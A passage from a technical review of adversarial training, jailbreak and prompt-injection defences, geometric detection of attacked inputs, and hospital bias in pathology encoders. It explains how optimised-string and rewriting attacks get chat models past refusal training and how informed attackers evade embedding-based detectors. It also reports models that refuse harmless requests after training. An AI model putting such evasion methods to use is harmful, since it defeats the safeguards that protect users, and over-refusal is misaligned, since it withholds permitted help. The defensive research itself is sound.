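- "Superb" has the embedding (1, 0), and its only permitted substitute is "terrific", at (−0.3, 0.95). No vector perturbation of length 0.05 changes the label, but the substitution does.

The perturbation budgets that researchers use for chat models are probably too small to reach other tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of a token embedding, with values from 0.05 to 0.1 in their main text and 0.3 for two models in their appendix. Two embeddings of average length that are 5% of that length apart have a cosine similarity of 0.999. At 30%, the cosine is still 0.955. Unless a token has a near-duplicate in the vocabulary, training with these budgets probably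 doesn't cover any real change of wording.

A budget large enough to reach other tokens would give a guarantee against substitutions, but it could also prevent the model from distinguishing words with different meanings. If "allow" and "forbid" had embeddings of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, they would be a distance of 1 apart. A model that gave the same answer for all perturbations up to that size would give the same answer whichever word was used. The guarantee would still not cover attacks that add text, because an added token has no original embedding to measure a distance from.

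Xhonneux and colleagues found that vector attacks with no size limit broke every model tested, including models that resisted most of the text attacks. With a small limit, vector robustness and text robustness cover different changes, so neither is stricter than the other. Only experiments can show whether training for one helps with the other.

### Continuous adversarial training of chat models

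Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get around this training. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether vector perturbations could strengthen it. For each harmful request x, they used a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The inner loop looks for the perturbation that makes h most probable, moving each token embedding by at most ε in the L2 norm. Training then lowers

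log p(h | E(x) + δ) − log p(r | E(x) + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The last term keeps the model from refusing everything. This method is called CAT (continuous adversarial training). A second method, CAPO, drops the last term and instead compares the probabilities of h and r with those of the original model.

R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks, needs about 166 million passes through the model in total. CAT needs 234,000, about 700 times fewer, and CAPO needs 553,000, about 300 times fewer.

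The table shows results before and after training. GCG is an attack that optimises a string of tokens, and PAIR is an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request. The attack columns give the share of 40 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test scored out of 100, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10.

| Model and method | GCG | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench |
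|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 69.4 → 67.2 | 8.14 → 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 60.3 → 56.7 | 7.28 → 5.51 |
| Llama2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.27 → 6.04 |

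Every model became much more robust to optimised strings, although training included no text attacks. Fine-tuning Gemma and Phi-3-Mini without perturbations changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the improvement came from the perturbations. Protection against rewritten requests was much less reliable. With only 40 requests, a measured attack success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

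Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under vector attacks and under GCG, and suggest using vector attacks to test text robustness with little compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would start at about 0.68. The comparison also does not include rewritten requests.

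Some of the robustness came from refusing too much. A model that refuses every request is perfectly robust to these attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of them before training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. R2D2 answered 42.5%. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to react to the phrasing.

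Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the vector attack but gave harder examples more weight in the training loss. An example's weight grows exponentially with its loss, at a rate that adapts during training. For Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, this lowered the average success rate of four kinds of text attack from 44.1% to 20.6%. With CAT, the rate fell from 10.0% to about 5.6%. One version of Llama-3-8B reached 0% but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. The method added little overhead, so uneven weighting seems worthwhile if the developer also checks for excessive refusals.

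### Why vector training might carry over to text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model. Their linear transformer reads N examples, each an input with its correct output, and predicts the output for a new input. The model embeds each input by multiplying it by a matrix W. During training, an attacker moves the embeddings by up to ε. In the test, the attacker moves the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ. Up to constant factors, the expected error under this attack is at most

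(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

where the singular values σᵢ are the factors by which W stretches its main directions. For a given W, a larger vector budget in training lowers this limit.

Robustness should also carry over in this model for a simpler reason. Moving an input by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value. If this bound is less than ε, the vector perturbations in training already include the input attack. This is not guaranteed for real tokens, because replacing one with another can cause a large change in the embedding. The theory assumes continuous inputs, so it does not address the gap between vectors and text that needs explaining.

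The limit also does not show that the model becomes less useful. If W stays fixed, increasing ε shrinks all the trained model's predictions towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly stable, and its error is part of the constant at the end of the formula.

Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. CAT took 6 to 16 minutes per model. It lowered GCG's success rate on all six, but the loss of usefulness varied greatly. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older model. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6% and the preference rate from 91.1% to 77.1%. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the preference rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%.

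The theory suggests that very large and very small singular values both weaken robustness, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for differences between singular values. On Vicuna-7B, the preference rate rose from 36.7% with plain CAT to 65.1% with the penalty, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. These results don't show that the penalty works, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself preserve usefulness. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold produced no clear trend.

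### Combining vectors with real text

In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of harmful requests with vector perturbations added, so each perturbation starts from a real text that may already be far from the original request. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of attack, or on both kinds applied separately.

The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven tests succeeded. The next column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from XSTest, a test for excessive refusals.

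| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Vectors only (CAT) | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Both, separately | 10% | 15% | 22.5% | 47.2% | – |
| Vectors around paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

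Training on perturbed vectors protected mainly against optimised strings, while training on paraphrases protected mainly against rewritten requests. This suggests that robustness to vectors is not just a stricter requirement, since the vector-trained model should then have done better on both. MixAT, which combines the two kinds of training, took less compute than CAT because it used 300 training steps instead of 760.

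MixAT gave similar protection on three larger models, where the "any attack" rate was 7.5% to 25%, compared with 82.5% to 92.5% for CAT. However, those models answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. On all four models, MMLU scores fell by at most about two points, but MT-Bench scores (out of 100 here) fell by 7 to 23 points. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss much of the loss of usefulness.

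Dékány and colleagues also tried generating the attacks only once, on the model before training, instead of updating them during training. With attacks generated only once, the "any attack" rate was 25% instead of 12.5% on Zephyr-7B, and on Llama3-8B it was 52.5% instead of 25%. These results support the earlier concern that training an encoder on perturbations computed for its original weights gives weaker protection.

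### Natural requests outside the training data

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons adversarial training can fail. The search for perturbations during training may miss the worst one near a training request, or the training requests may not cover the ways people naturally express the same thing. For example, a request in the past tense or in another language may lie outside the training data even if no attacker optimised it.

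To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues had a second language model generate many natural requests that fit a given harmful answer. They then added vector perturbations to these requests, limiting only the number of inner steps and not the size of the perturbation. The table shows the success rates of attacks on 100 harmful requests to Llama3-8B.

| Training | GCG | Random variations of the request | Generated natural requests | Any attack |
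|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Vectors only (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated requests only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Used alone, the two methods were equally weak overall but failed against different attacks. Vector training blocked small variations on known requests, while training on the generated text blocked requests far from any that vector training had covered. On Qwen2.5-14B, the "any attack" rate was 93% with CAT and 18% with both methods.

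The combined method's advantage comes almost entirely from the test with generated requests, which used the same kind of generator as the method's training. It did about as well as CAT against the other attacks. A test using natural requests from a different source would be fairer.

An "any attack" rate also depends heavily on which attacks are included. Dékány and colleagues measured 15% for Llama3-8B trained with MixAT and some GCG strings. Hu and colleagues measured 77% for the same model and training method because they included generated requests among their attacks.

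Increased coverage did not prevent the loss of usefulness. Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of XSTest's harmless requests before training and 46.4% after either CAT or the combined method. These figures are not comparable with those of Dékány and colleagues, who measured 98.0% for the model before training.

### Deeper layers and hidden instructions

Researchers also perturb vectors in later layers, a method called latent adversarial training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied it in classifiers built from language models. They estimate that eight inner steps take about two-thirds of the training computation. To reduce this, they computed perturbations on a smaller copy of the model and applied them to the full one. They also froze the model and trained only a small correction to its internal vectors,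 which has 0.0118% as many parameters as the model. Together, these changes cut computation by 29.6% on average, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness.

They also prove that correcting only the last token's vector is generally not enough. The next layer combines information from all the tokens, so perturbations of earlier tokens can still reach the last one.

In one recent test, training with vectors brought no benefit over training on text. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore instructions hidden in documents or websites, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time on the undefended model and 1.8% after training on fixed text examples. They succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after six versions of training that inserted ten adjustable vectors into the hidden instructions. The least useful of these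 six models scored 25.9% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 46.7% for the model trained on fixed text.

Doubling the inner steps from five to ten increased robustness for all three placements of the vectors but mostly reduced usefulness. Chen and colleagues therefore used text attacks in the rest of their work, noting that real attackers supply text rather than arbitrary vectors.

However, the comparison probably favours training on fixed text. Chen and colleagues report that attacks that adapt to the model succeed more than 95% of the time against an earlier defence trained this way, so a success rate of 1.8% suggests that the comparison used fixed attacks similar to those in training. The comparison does not show whether vector training would have helped against adaptive attacks.

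## Can geometry reveal that an input has been attacked?

Making a model resist every perturbation is hard, so some researchers try to detect attacked inputs and reject them. They hypothesise that an attack pushes embeddings into regions where the embeddings of ordinary inputs rarely lie. A defender can't use embedding displacement or neighbour recovery to detect an attack, because both require the unperturbed original, so a detector has to compare each new embedding with a reference set of ordinary ones.

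Experiments on this hypothesis can support three different claims:

- Attacked inputs differ from ordinary inputs on average.
- A detector can recognise individual attacked inputs without rejecting many ordinary ones.
- The detector still works against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it.

Most studies evaluate detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

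### Measuring how unusual an embedding is

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the surrounding embeddings form a flat sheet, doubling the distance takes in about four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid, it takes in eight times as many. In a region with many dimensions, most of the neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the furthest one. The usual estimate uses the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

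LID = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Suppose the embedding of a horse photograph lies on a line with four other embeddings, which are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from it. The formula gives 1.7, which is higher than the line's true dimension of 1 because four neighbours are too few for a good estimate. If an attack moves the horse's embedding 4 units at right angles to the line, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the estimate rises to 5.9.

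Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much ordinary embeddings vary in each direction. With μ for their mean and Σ for their covariance matrix, the squared distance of an embedding z is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If ordinary embeddings vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 10 is 1 standard deviation in the first direction and 10 in the second. A small shift in a direction where ordinary embeddings vary little can therefore stand out.

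Persistent homology describes the shape of a whole set of points. The method joins all pairs of points closer than a certain distance, then gradually increases that distance. As it grows, separate pieces merge, chains of points close into loops, and surfaces may close around voids. The loops and voids fill in at larger distances. The result is a list of the distances at which each feature appears and disappears. For twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at a distance of 0.52, when neighbouring points join, and fills in at 1.73. Features that persist over a wide range usually reflect the overall shape of the data, while short-lived ones are often noise.

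### The rise and fall of detection by LID

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that attacked inputs should have a high LID because their neighbours come from several different groups of ordinary data. They computed each image's LID at every layer of a network, using batches of 100 ordinary images as the reference set, and trained a simple classifier on the results. The training data included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so that the classifier would not learn to flag all noise.

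On CIFAR-10, the LID detector had an AUC of 98.9% against an attack that searches for the smallest change that works, and 82.4% against a single-step attack. When trained only on the single-step attack, it still reached 93.3% against the stronger smallest-change attack. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, got better results with the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With both detectors set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, theirs caught 95.8% of the images altered by a smallest-change attack, and the LID detector caught 82.9%.

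Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's loss. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argued that the attack's search had got stuck, because an attack with no limit on the size of its perturbation should always be able to succeed. They blamed the penalty's gradient, which accounts only for the current nearest neighbours, although other embeddings may become the nearest as the attacked one moves.

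Athalye and colleagues then evaded the detector without using LID. They attacked only the classifier and continued until it was highly confident in the wrong label. With a budget of about 4/255, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the attacked images as ordinary, compared with 98% of unmodified ones, so it was almost useless. They asked whether high LID is a property of adversarial examples in general or only a by-product of certain attacks.

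Training the detector on more confident attacks did not solve the problem. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained a separate LID detector for each confidence setting of the attack and tested it at the same setting. These are their results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack's confidence setting | AUC | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% |
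| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% |

An AUC of 83% means that attacked images still differed clearly from ordinary ones on average, but the detector missed more than half of the attacked images. When Lu and colleagues trained one detector on all the confidence settings, it caught fewer than 45% of attacked images at every setting. Attacks computed on a different network were also hard to detect. On handwritten digits, one such attack fooled the target network on 98% of images, and the detector flagged only 31%.

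These failures probably do not happen only because a confident attack carries the embedding past the sparsely populated boundary and into the cluster of the wrong class. The attack that Ma and colleagues detected best on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 99.8%, kept going for 50 steps whether or not the label had already changed.

### Why strong claims of detection need checking

Other detectors have failed as the LID detector did. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten earlier detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. It concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

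There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that is robust within a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust within ε/2. The construction is simple:

1. The classifier receives a picture that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2.
2. It searches all pictures within ε/2 of this one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label.
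3. The search always succeeds if the detector accepts the original, because the original is within reach.
4. Every picture the search can find is within ε of the original, so a robust detector accepts it only if its label is correct.

The search would take far too long to run, but the proof gives a way to check published results. If a detector accepted 80% of ImageNet photographs with the correct label and rejected every misleading version of them within 8/255, the proof would imply a classifier with 80% accuracy under attack at 4/255. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reached only 62.12%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

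### GeoDetect

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) revived these measures for models that combine images and text. They observe that the embeddings of such models are anisotropic, so ordinary inputs leave many directions almost unused. An attack that moves an embedding in those directions should increase the embedding's distance from ordinary ones. In a test on CLIP, attacked embeddings did extend further into the directions that ordinary embeddings used least.

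Their theorem states that if attacked embeddings lie far enough from the surface on which ordinary ones lie, they are also further, on average, from a random ordinary embedding than ordinary embeddings are from one another. A smaller distance from the surface does not guarantee this. For example, the centre of a sphere is off its surface but closer to random points on the surface than those points typically are to one another. Similarly, a hub near the centre of the data tends to be closer than usual to other embeddings.

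The theory also assumes that the attacker makes the displacement as large as possible in Mahalanobis distance, which is the kind of movement a geometric detector is designed to detect. At most, the argument supports an average difference for attackers who don't try to avoid detection.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP and two other models, ALBEF and TCL, which use an extra encoder to merge image and text. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and targeted the image embedding, the merged embedding, or image and text together. The researchers tried four scores: LID, Mahalanobis distance, the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, and an estimate of how densely ordinary embeddings fill the region.

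The scores worked very well on CLIP against attackers who ignored the detector. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, every score had an AUC of at least 96.6% on all five classification datasets. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score could catch 95% of images from the attack on the image embedding while wrongly flagging 1.62% of ordinary ones. Even at that low false-positive rate, about 94% of alarms would be false if only one image in 1,000 were attacked.

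Detection was much worse when the attack targeted the merged embedding. On ImageNet with ALBEF, the AUC ranged from 52% for the nearest-neighbour score to 81% for Mahalanobis distance. With TCL, in searches that matched images to text, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 33% to 34%. An AUC below 50% means that attacked images usually looked more ordinary than unattacked ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. One likely reason is that this score uses only the image encoder's output, and the attack can succeed without moving that output far from those of ordinary images.

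Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the detector works. These attackers added to their loss a penalty for suspicious scores, but did not know which ordinary images the detector would use for comparison. The table gives the AUC for attacks on the image embedding on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Model | Neighbour distance, unaware attacker | Neighbour distance, informed attacker | LID, unaware attacker | LID, informed attacker |
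|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

The informed attacker reduced the nearest-neighbour score to little better than guessing on ALBEF and TCL. LID held up better on three of the four models but failed completely on the ViT version of CLIP. On MS COCO, the AUC against the same attack was 68% to 74% for neighbour distance and 84% to 93% for LID. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect "remains effective" under such attacks is too generous for neighbour distance, and whether it holds for LID depends on the model and the dataset.

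Some of the better results may also reflect a weak attack. For attacks on ALBEF's merged embedding, the AUC of LID on Flickr30k rose from 74.3% to 89.8% when the attacker took the detector into account. An informed attacker can always reuse the original perturbation, so knowing about the detector should not make the attack easier to detect. The search for a better perturbation probably failed, much as it had for Ma and colleagues. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect also remained robust to a second kind of informed attack, which alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector. However, they also describe the results on Flickr30k and COCO as robust.

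### The shape of thousands of inputs

Persistent homology has also been used to study attacks on image classifiers and language models. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) looked for images whose pattern of activity in the network did not match the label the network gave them. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applied persistent homology to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The main test used prompts with retrieved text, some of which contained hidden instructions, and recorded the model's internal vector for the last token of each prompt.

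They then drew 64 random groups of 4,096 ordinary prompts and 64 groups of 4,096 attacked ones, and summarised the shape of each group in 41 numbers. After removing numbers that largely duplicated others, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of group. The classifier was 100% accurate at every layer tested in all six models.

This result is for groups of prompts, and a very small average difference is enough to separate groups of this size. Suppose a measurement were higher for attacked prompts by a tenth of its standard deviation. Classifying a single prompt by this measurement would be correct about 52% of the time, but classifying a group of 4,096 prompts by their average would be correct about 99.9% of the time. Perfect accuracy on groups is therefore strong evidence of an average difference, but it doesn't show that individual prompts can be classified reliably,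 which a company would need to do to block a single malicious email.

Fay and colleagues detected individual attacked prompts in this data with a simpler method than topology. On Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis, which draws a flat boundary between two classes, separated individual ordinary and attacked prompts with 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the four later layers tested. They present topology mainly as a way to understand how the two kinds of prompt differ, not as a better detector.

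Fay and colleagues call the difference between attacked and normal groups "topological compression". In attacked groups, separate points joined at larger distances, and there were usually fewer loops, which lasted longer. In the largest model, the number of loops did not consistently rise or fall. The most informative number in the main analysis was the average distance at which separate pieces merge. This mostly measures how far apart the points are, so much of the signal may come from ordinary spacing and little from loops. Fay and colleagues note that the two are strongly correlated in their data.

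A further analysis computed a shape for each prompt by treating every neuron as a point in a plane, with its values in two successive layers as coordinates. The averages for ordinary and attacked prompts diverged from about layer 12 in Mistral 7B, but this difference does not give a detection rate.

Fay and colleagues found the same pattern in emails from a public contest, some of which people had written to evade a detector based on internal vectors. Those attackers wanted to fool a different detector, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to imitate the topology of ordinary prompts.

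### One very short distance

Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, argue that a detector can be almost perfect and still be fragile. They trained three small BERT-family language models to sort prompts into four classes: clean prompts, prompts with an instruction added at the start, prompts with one added at the end, and obfuscated prompts. To obfuscate a prompt, they randomly combined changes such as replacing Latin letters with similar Cyrillic ones, inserting invisible characters or emoji, and adding fragments of instructions. All three models were at least 99.3% accurate.

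Mashaido and Das then measured distances between prompt embeddings in one model, DistilBERT. The average distance was 1.71 between two clean prompts and 24.34 between a clean prompt and an obfuscated one. However, the closest clean and obfuscated prompts were only 1.02 apart. They call this "latent embedding collapse" and take it as evidence of severe fragility that accuracy does not reveal.

A minimum distance shows that at least one obfuscated prompt lay among the clean ones, but not how many did. It also depends on sample size, because adding prompts can lower the minimum but never raise it. With 1,000 prompts of each kind there are a million pairs, and a single unusual pair determines the result. The random procedure may have left the obfuscated prompt in that pair almost unchanged, in which case it was not much of an attack.

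The other distances give a better idea of how common the overlap was. The distances between clean and obfuscated prompts had a standard deviation of 4.51, compared with 0.23 for the distances between clean prompts and prompts with an instruction at the end. If about 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay inside the clean cluster, where prompts are usually 1.7 apart, and the rest were about 25.2 from the clean prompts, that would reproduce both the mean of 24.34 and the standard deviation of 4.51. It would also roughly explain the distances among the obfuscated prompts, which averaged 3.33 with a standard deviation of 6.23.

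If this reconstruction is right, the overlap probably lowered the reported accuracy. With four classes of equal size, 4% of the obfuscated prompts are 1% of all prompts. If the model had labelled all of these as clean and made no other mistakes, its accuracy would have been 99.0%, close to the reported 99.3%. The "collapsed" prompts may be the ones the model got wrong. Mashaido and Das describe them as correctly classified, but do not report the model's prediction for the closest pair.

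Mashaido and Das are right that high accuracy does not prove robustness, but a minimum distance of 1.02 is weak evidence of fragility. A direct test would search for obfuscations that move a malicious prompt into the clean cluster while keeping its instruction effective. Mashaido and Das applied their changes at random, so neither the accuracy nor the distances show how well the detector would withstand such a search.

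## Differences between hospitals: evidence from pathology images

Two hospitals' images of the same disease can look different even when nobody has tampered with them. To diagnose cancer, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and scans the glass slide. Software then divides the scan into small square tiles, and a pathology encoder computes an embedding for each tile. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of non-biological variation.

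Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, shows how this variation affects embeddings. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, three of which used the same model of scanner, while the other two each used a different one. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, used an algorithm to group the Phikon-v2 encoder's embeddings of tiles from these slides. They compared the groups with the hospitals and with the diagnoses, using a measure that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The agreement was 0.46 for hospitals and 0.00 for tumour or normal tissue. Embeddings from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cloud.

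Phikon-v2's embeddings still contain information about the diagnosis. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) classified Camelyon tiles from two of the hospitals by their nearest neighbours. With Phikon-v2's embeddings, this recovered the diagnosis with 95.4% accuracy and the hospital with 99.9%. Across 20 pathology encoders, accuracy was 93% to 99% for the diagnosis and 91% to 100% for the hospital. Every encoder's embeddings contain both kinds of information, so the encoders differ mainly in which kind has more influence on the distances between embeddings.

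### The robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed to measure this by counting neighbours. For every tile they took the 50 nearest other tiles and computed

original index = neighbours with the same disease / neighbours from the same hospital

On 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres, the index ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only encoder above 1.

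PathoROB, a public benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, uses a different formula. According to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, where some of them work, it contains about 100,000 tiles of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index counts only the neighbours that match the tile in one respect and differ in the other:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease from another hospital, and OS is the number with another disease from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

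| Neighbour | Number |
|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 |
| Tumour, hospital B (SO) | 2 |
| Normal, hospital A (OS) | 3 |
| Normal, hospital B | 0 |

Seven neighbours share the diagnosis and eight share the hospital, so the original index is 7/8, or 0.88. The PathoROB index is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. The five tumour tiles from hospital A could be close because of the diagnosis or the hospital. They pull the original index towards 1, but the PathoROB index leaves them out. For a whole dataset, PathoROB adds up the counts over all tiles before dividing.

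*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues found values from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 encoders. An average over datasets can hide a near-total failure on one of them. For Phikon-v2, Filiot and colleagues measured 0.768 on tissue from the oesophagus, 0.619 on several cancer types and 0.019 on Camelyon, which average to 0.469. The Camelyon value means there were about 50 OS neighbours for every SO neighbour.

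The datasets also have different chance levels. Camelyon has equal numbers of tiles for two diagnoses and two hospitals, so an encoder with random embeddings would score 0.5. The oesophagus set has six tissue types from three hospitals, which gives each tile two groups of possible SO neighbours and five of OS neighbours, so random embeddings would score 2/7, or 0.29. Many encoders score far below chance on Camelyon. In Grisi and colleagues' test, a DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.561 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was the worst of all at recovering the diagnosis.

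Grisi and colleagues object that the index ignores many tiles. On Camelyon it uses 11 neighbours per tile, and often all of them match the tile in both respects. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of the tiles contributed to the score, so different encoders were in effect tested on different tiles. Their alternative gives every tile a margin:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_OS and d_SO are the average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind. The best encoders had a median margin of 0.20, which means the misleading neighbours were 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones. Even with Virchow2, one of these encoders, 12.9% of tiles had a margin of zero or less, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L, the worst encoder.

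The new margin ranks the encoders in almost the same order as the index, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon. A nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at recognising the hospital gives nearly the same ranking in reverse (−0.94). The margin's main advantage is that it identifies individual tiles whose embeddings reflect the hospital more than the disease.

### When hospital and disease go together

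A hospital signature does the most harm when it helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data. Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 tiles to a training set of 100 tumour and 100 normal tiles. If each hospital supplies 50 of each kind, knowing the hospital doesn't help to predict the diagnosis. But if hospital A supplies all the tumour tiles and hospital B all the normal ones, a linear probe that has only learned to recognise the hospital makes no mistakes in training. The same probe would be right half the time on a test set where each hospital supplies equal numbers of both kinds.

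PathoROB varies the training data between these two extremes and keeps the number of tiles per disease and per hospital fixed. Grisi and colleagues ran this test on 20 encoders and measured what fraction of its above-chance accuracy each probe lost. They chose this measure because, on a two-class task, falls from 60% to 50% and from 95% to 79.2% are both relative drops of about 17%, but the first removes all of the above-chance accuracy and the second only about a third.

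Encoders with a higher median margin lost less performance. The rank correlations were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.93 on the three datasets, and the PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well (0.86 to 0.92). With 20 encoders, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and several of the encoders are related. These results still support ranking encoders by geometry more strongly than the tests on everyday photographs do. Some of the agreement is expected, because the score and the probe both test whether hospital or disease dominates the same embeddings, and on two of the datasets they use the same tiles. The correlations for the margin fell to 0.64 to 0.85 on hospitals absent from the training data, where other differences also matter.

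Encoders that compute one embedding for a whole slide fit the pattern less well. Grisi and colleagues tested four of them on prostate biopsies. PRISM had the highest median margin, 0.26, and lost 7.8% of its accuracy above chance. MOOZY's median margin was slightly negative, yet it lost only 6.5%. Its training data included the collection these biopsies came from, which may have helped it.

Individual errors show how the shortcut works. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. de Jong and colleagues checked which centres supplied the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to assign tiles to the wrong cancer type. With five centres, 20% of these neighbours would come from the tile's own centre by chance, but in Phikon-v2's embeddings, over 95% of the closest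 ones did.

### Removing the hospital signature

Developers can adjust the colours of the images to a common standard, or adjust the embeddings so that their statistics are similar across hospitals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues found that using both corrections did not eliminate the loss of performance across hospitals, though BIFOLD calls the reduction in risk substantial.

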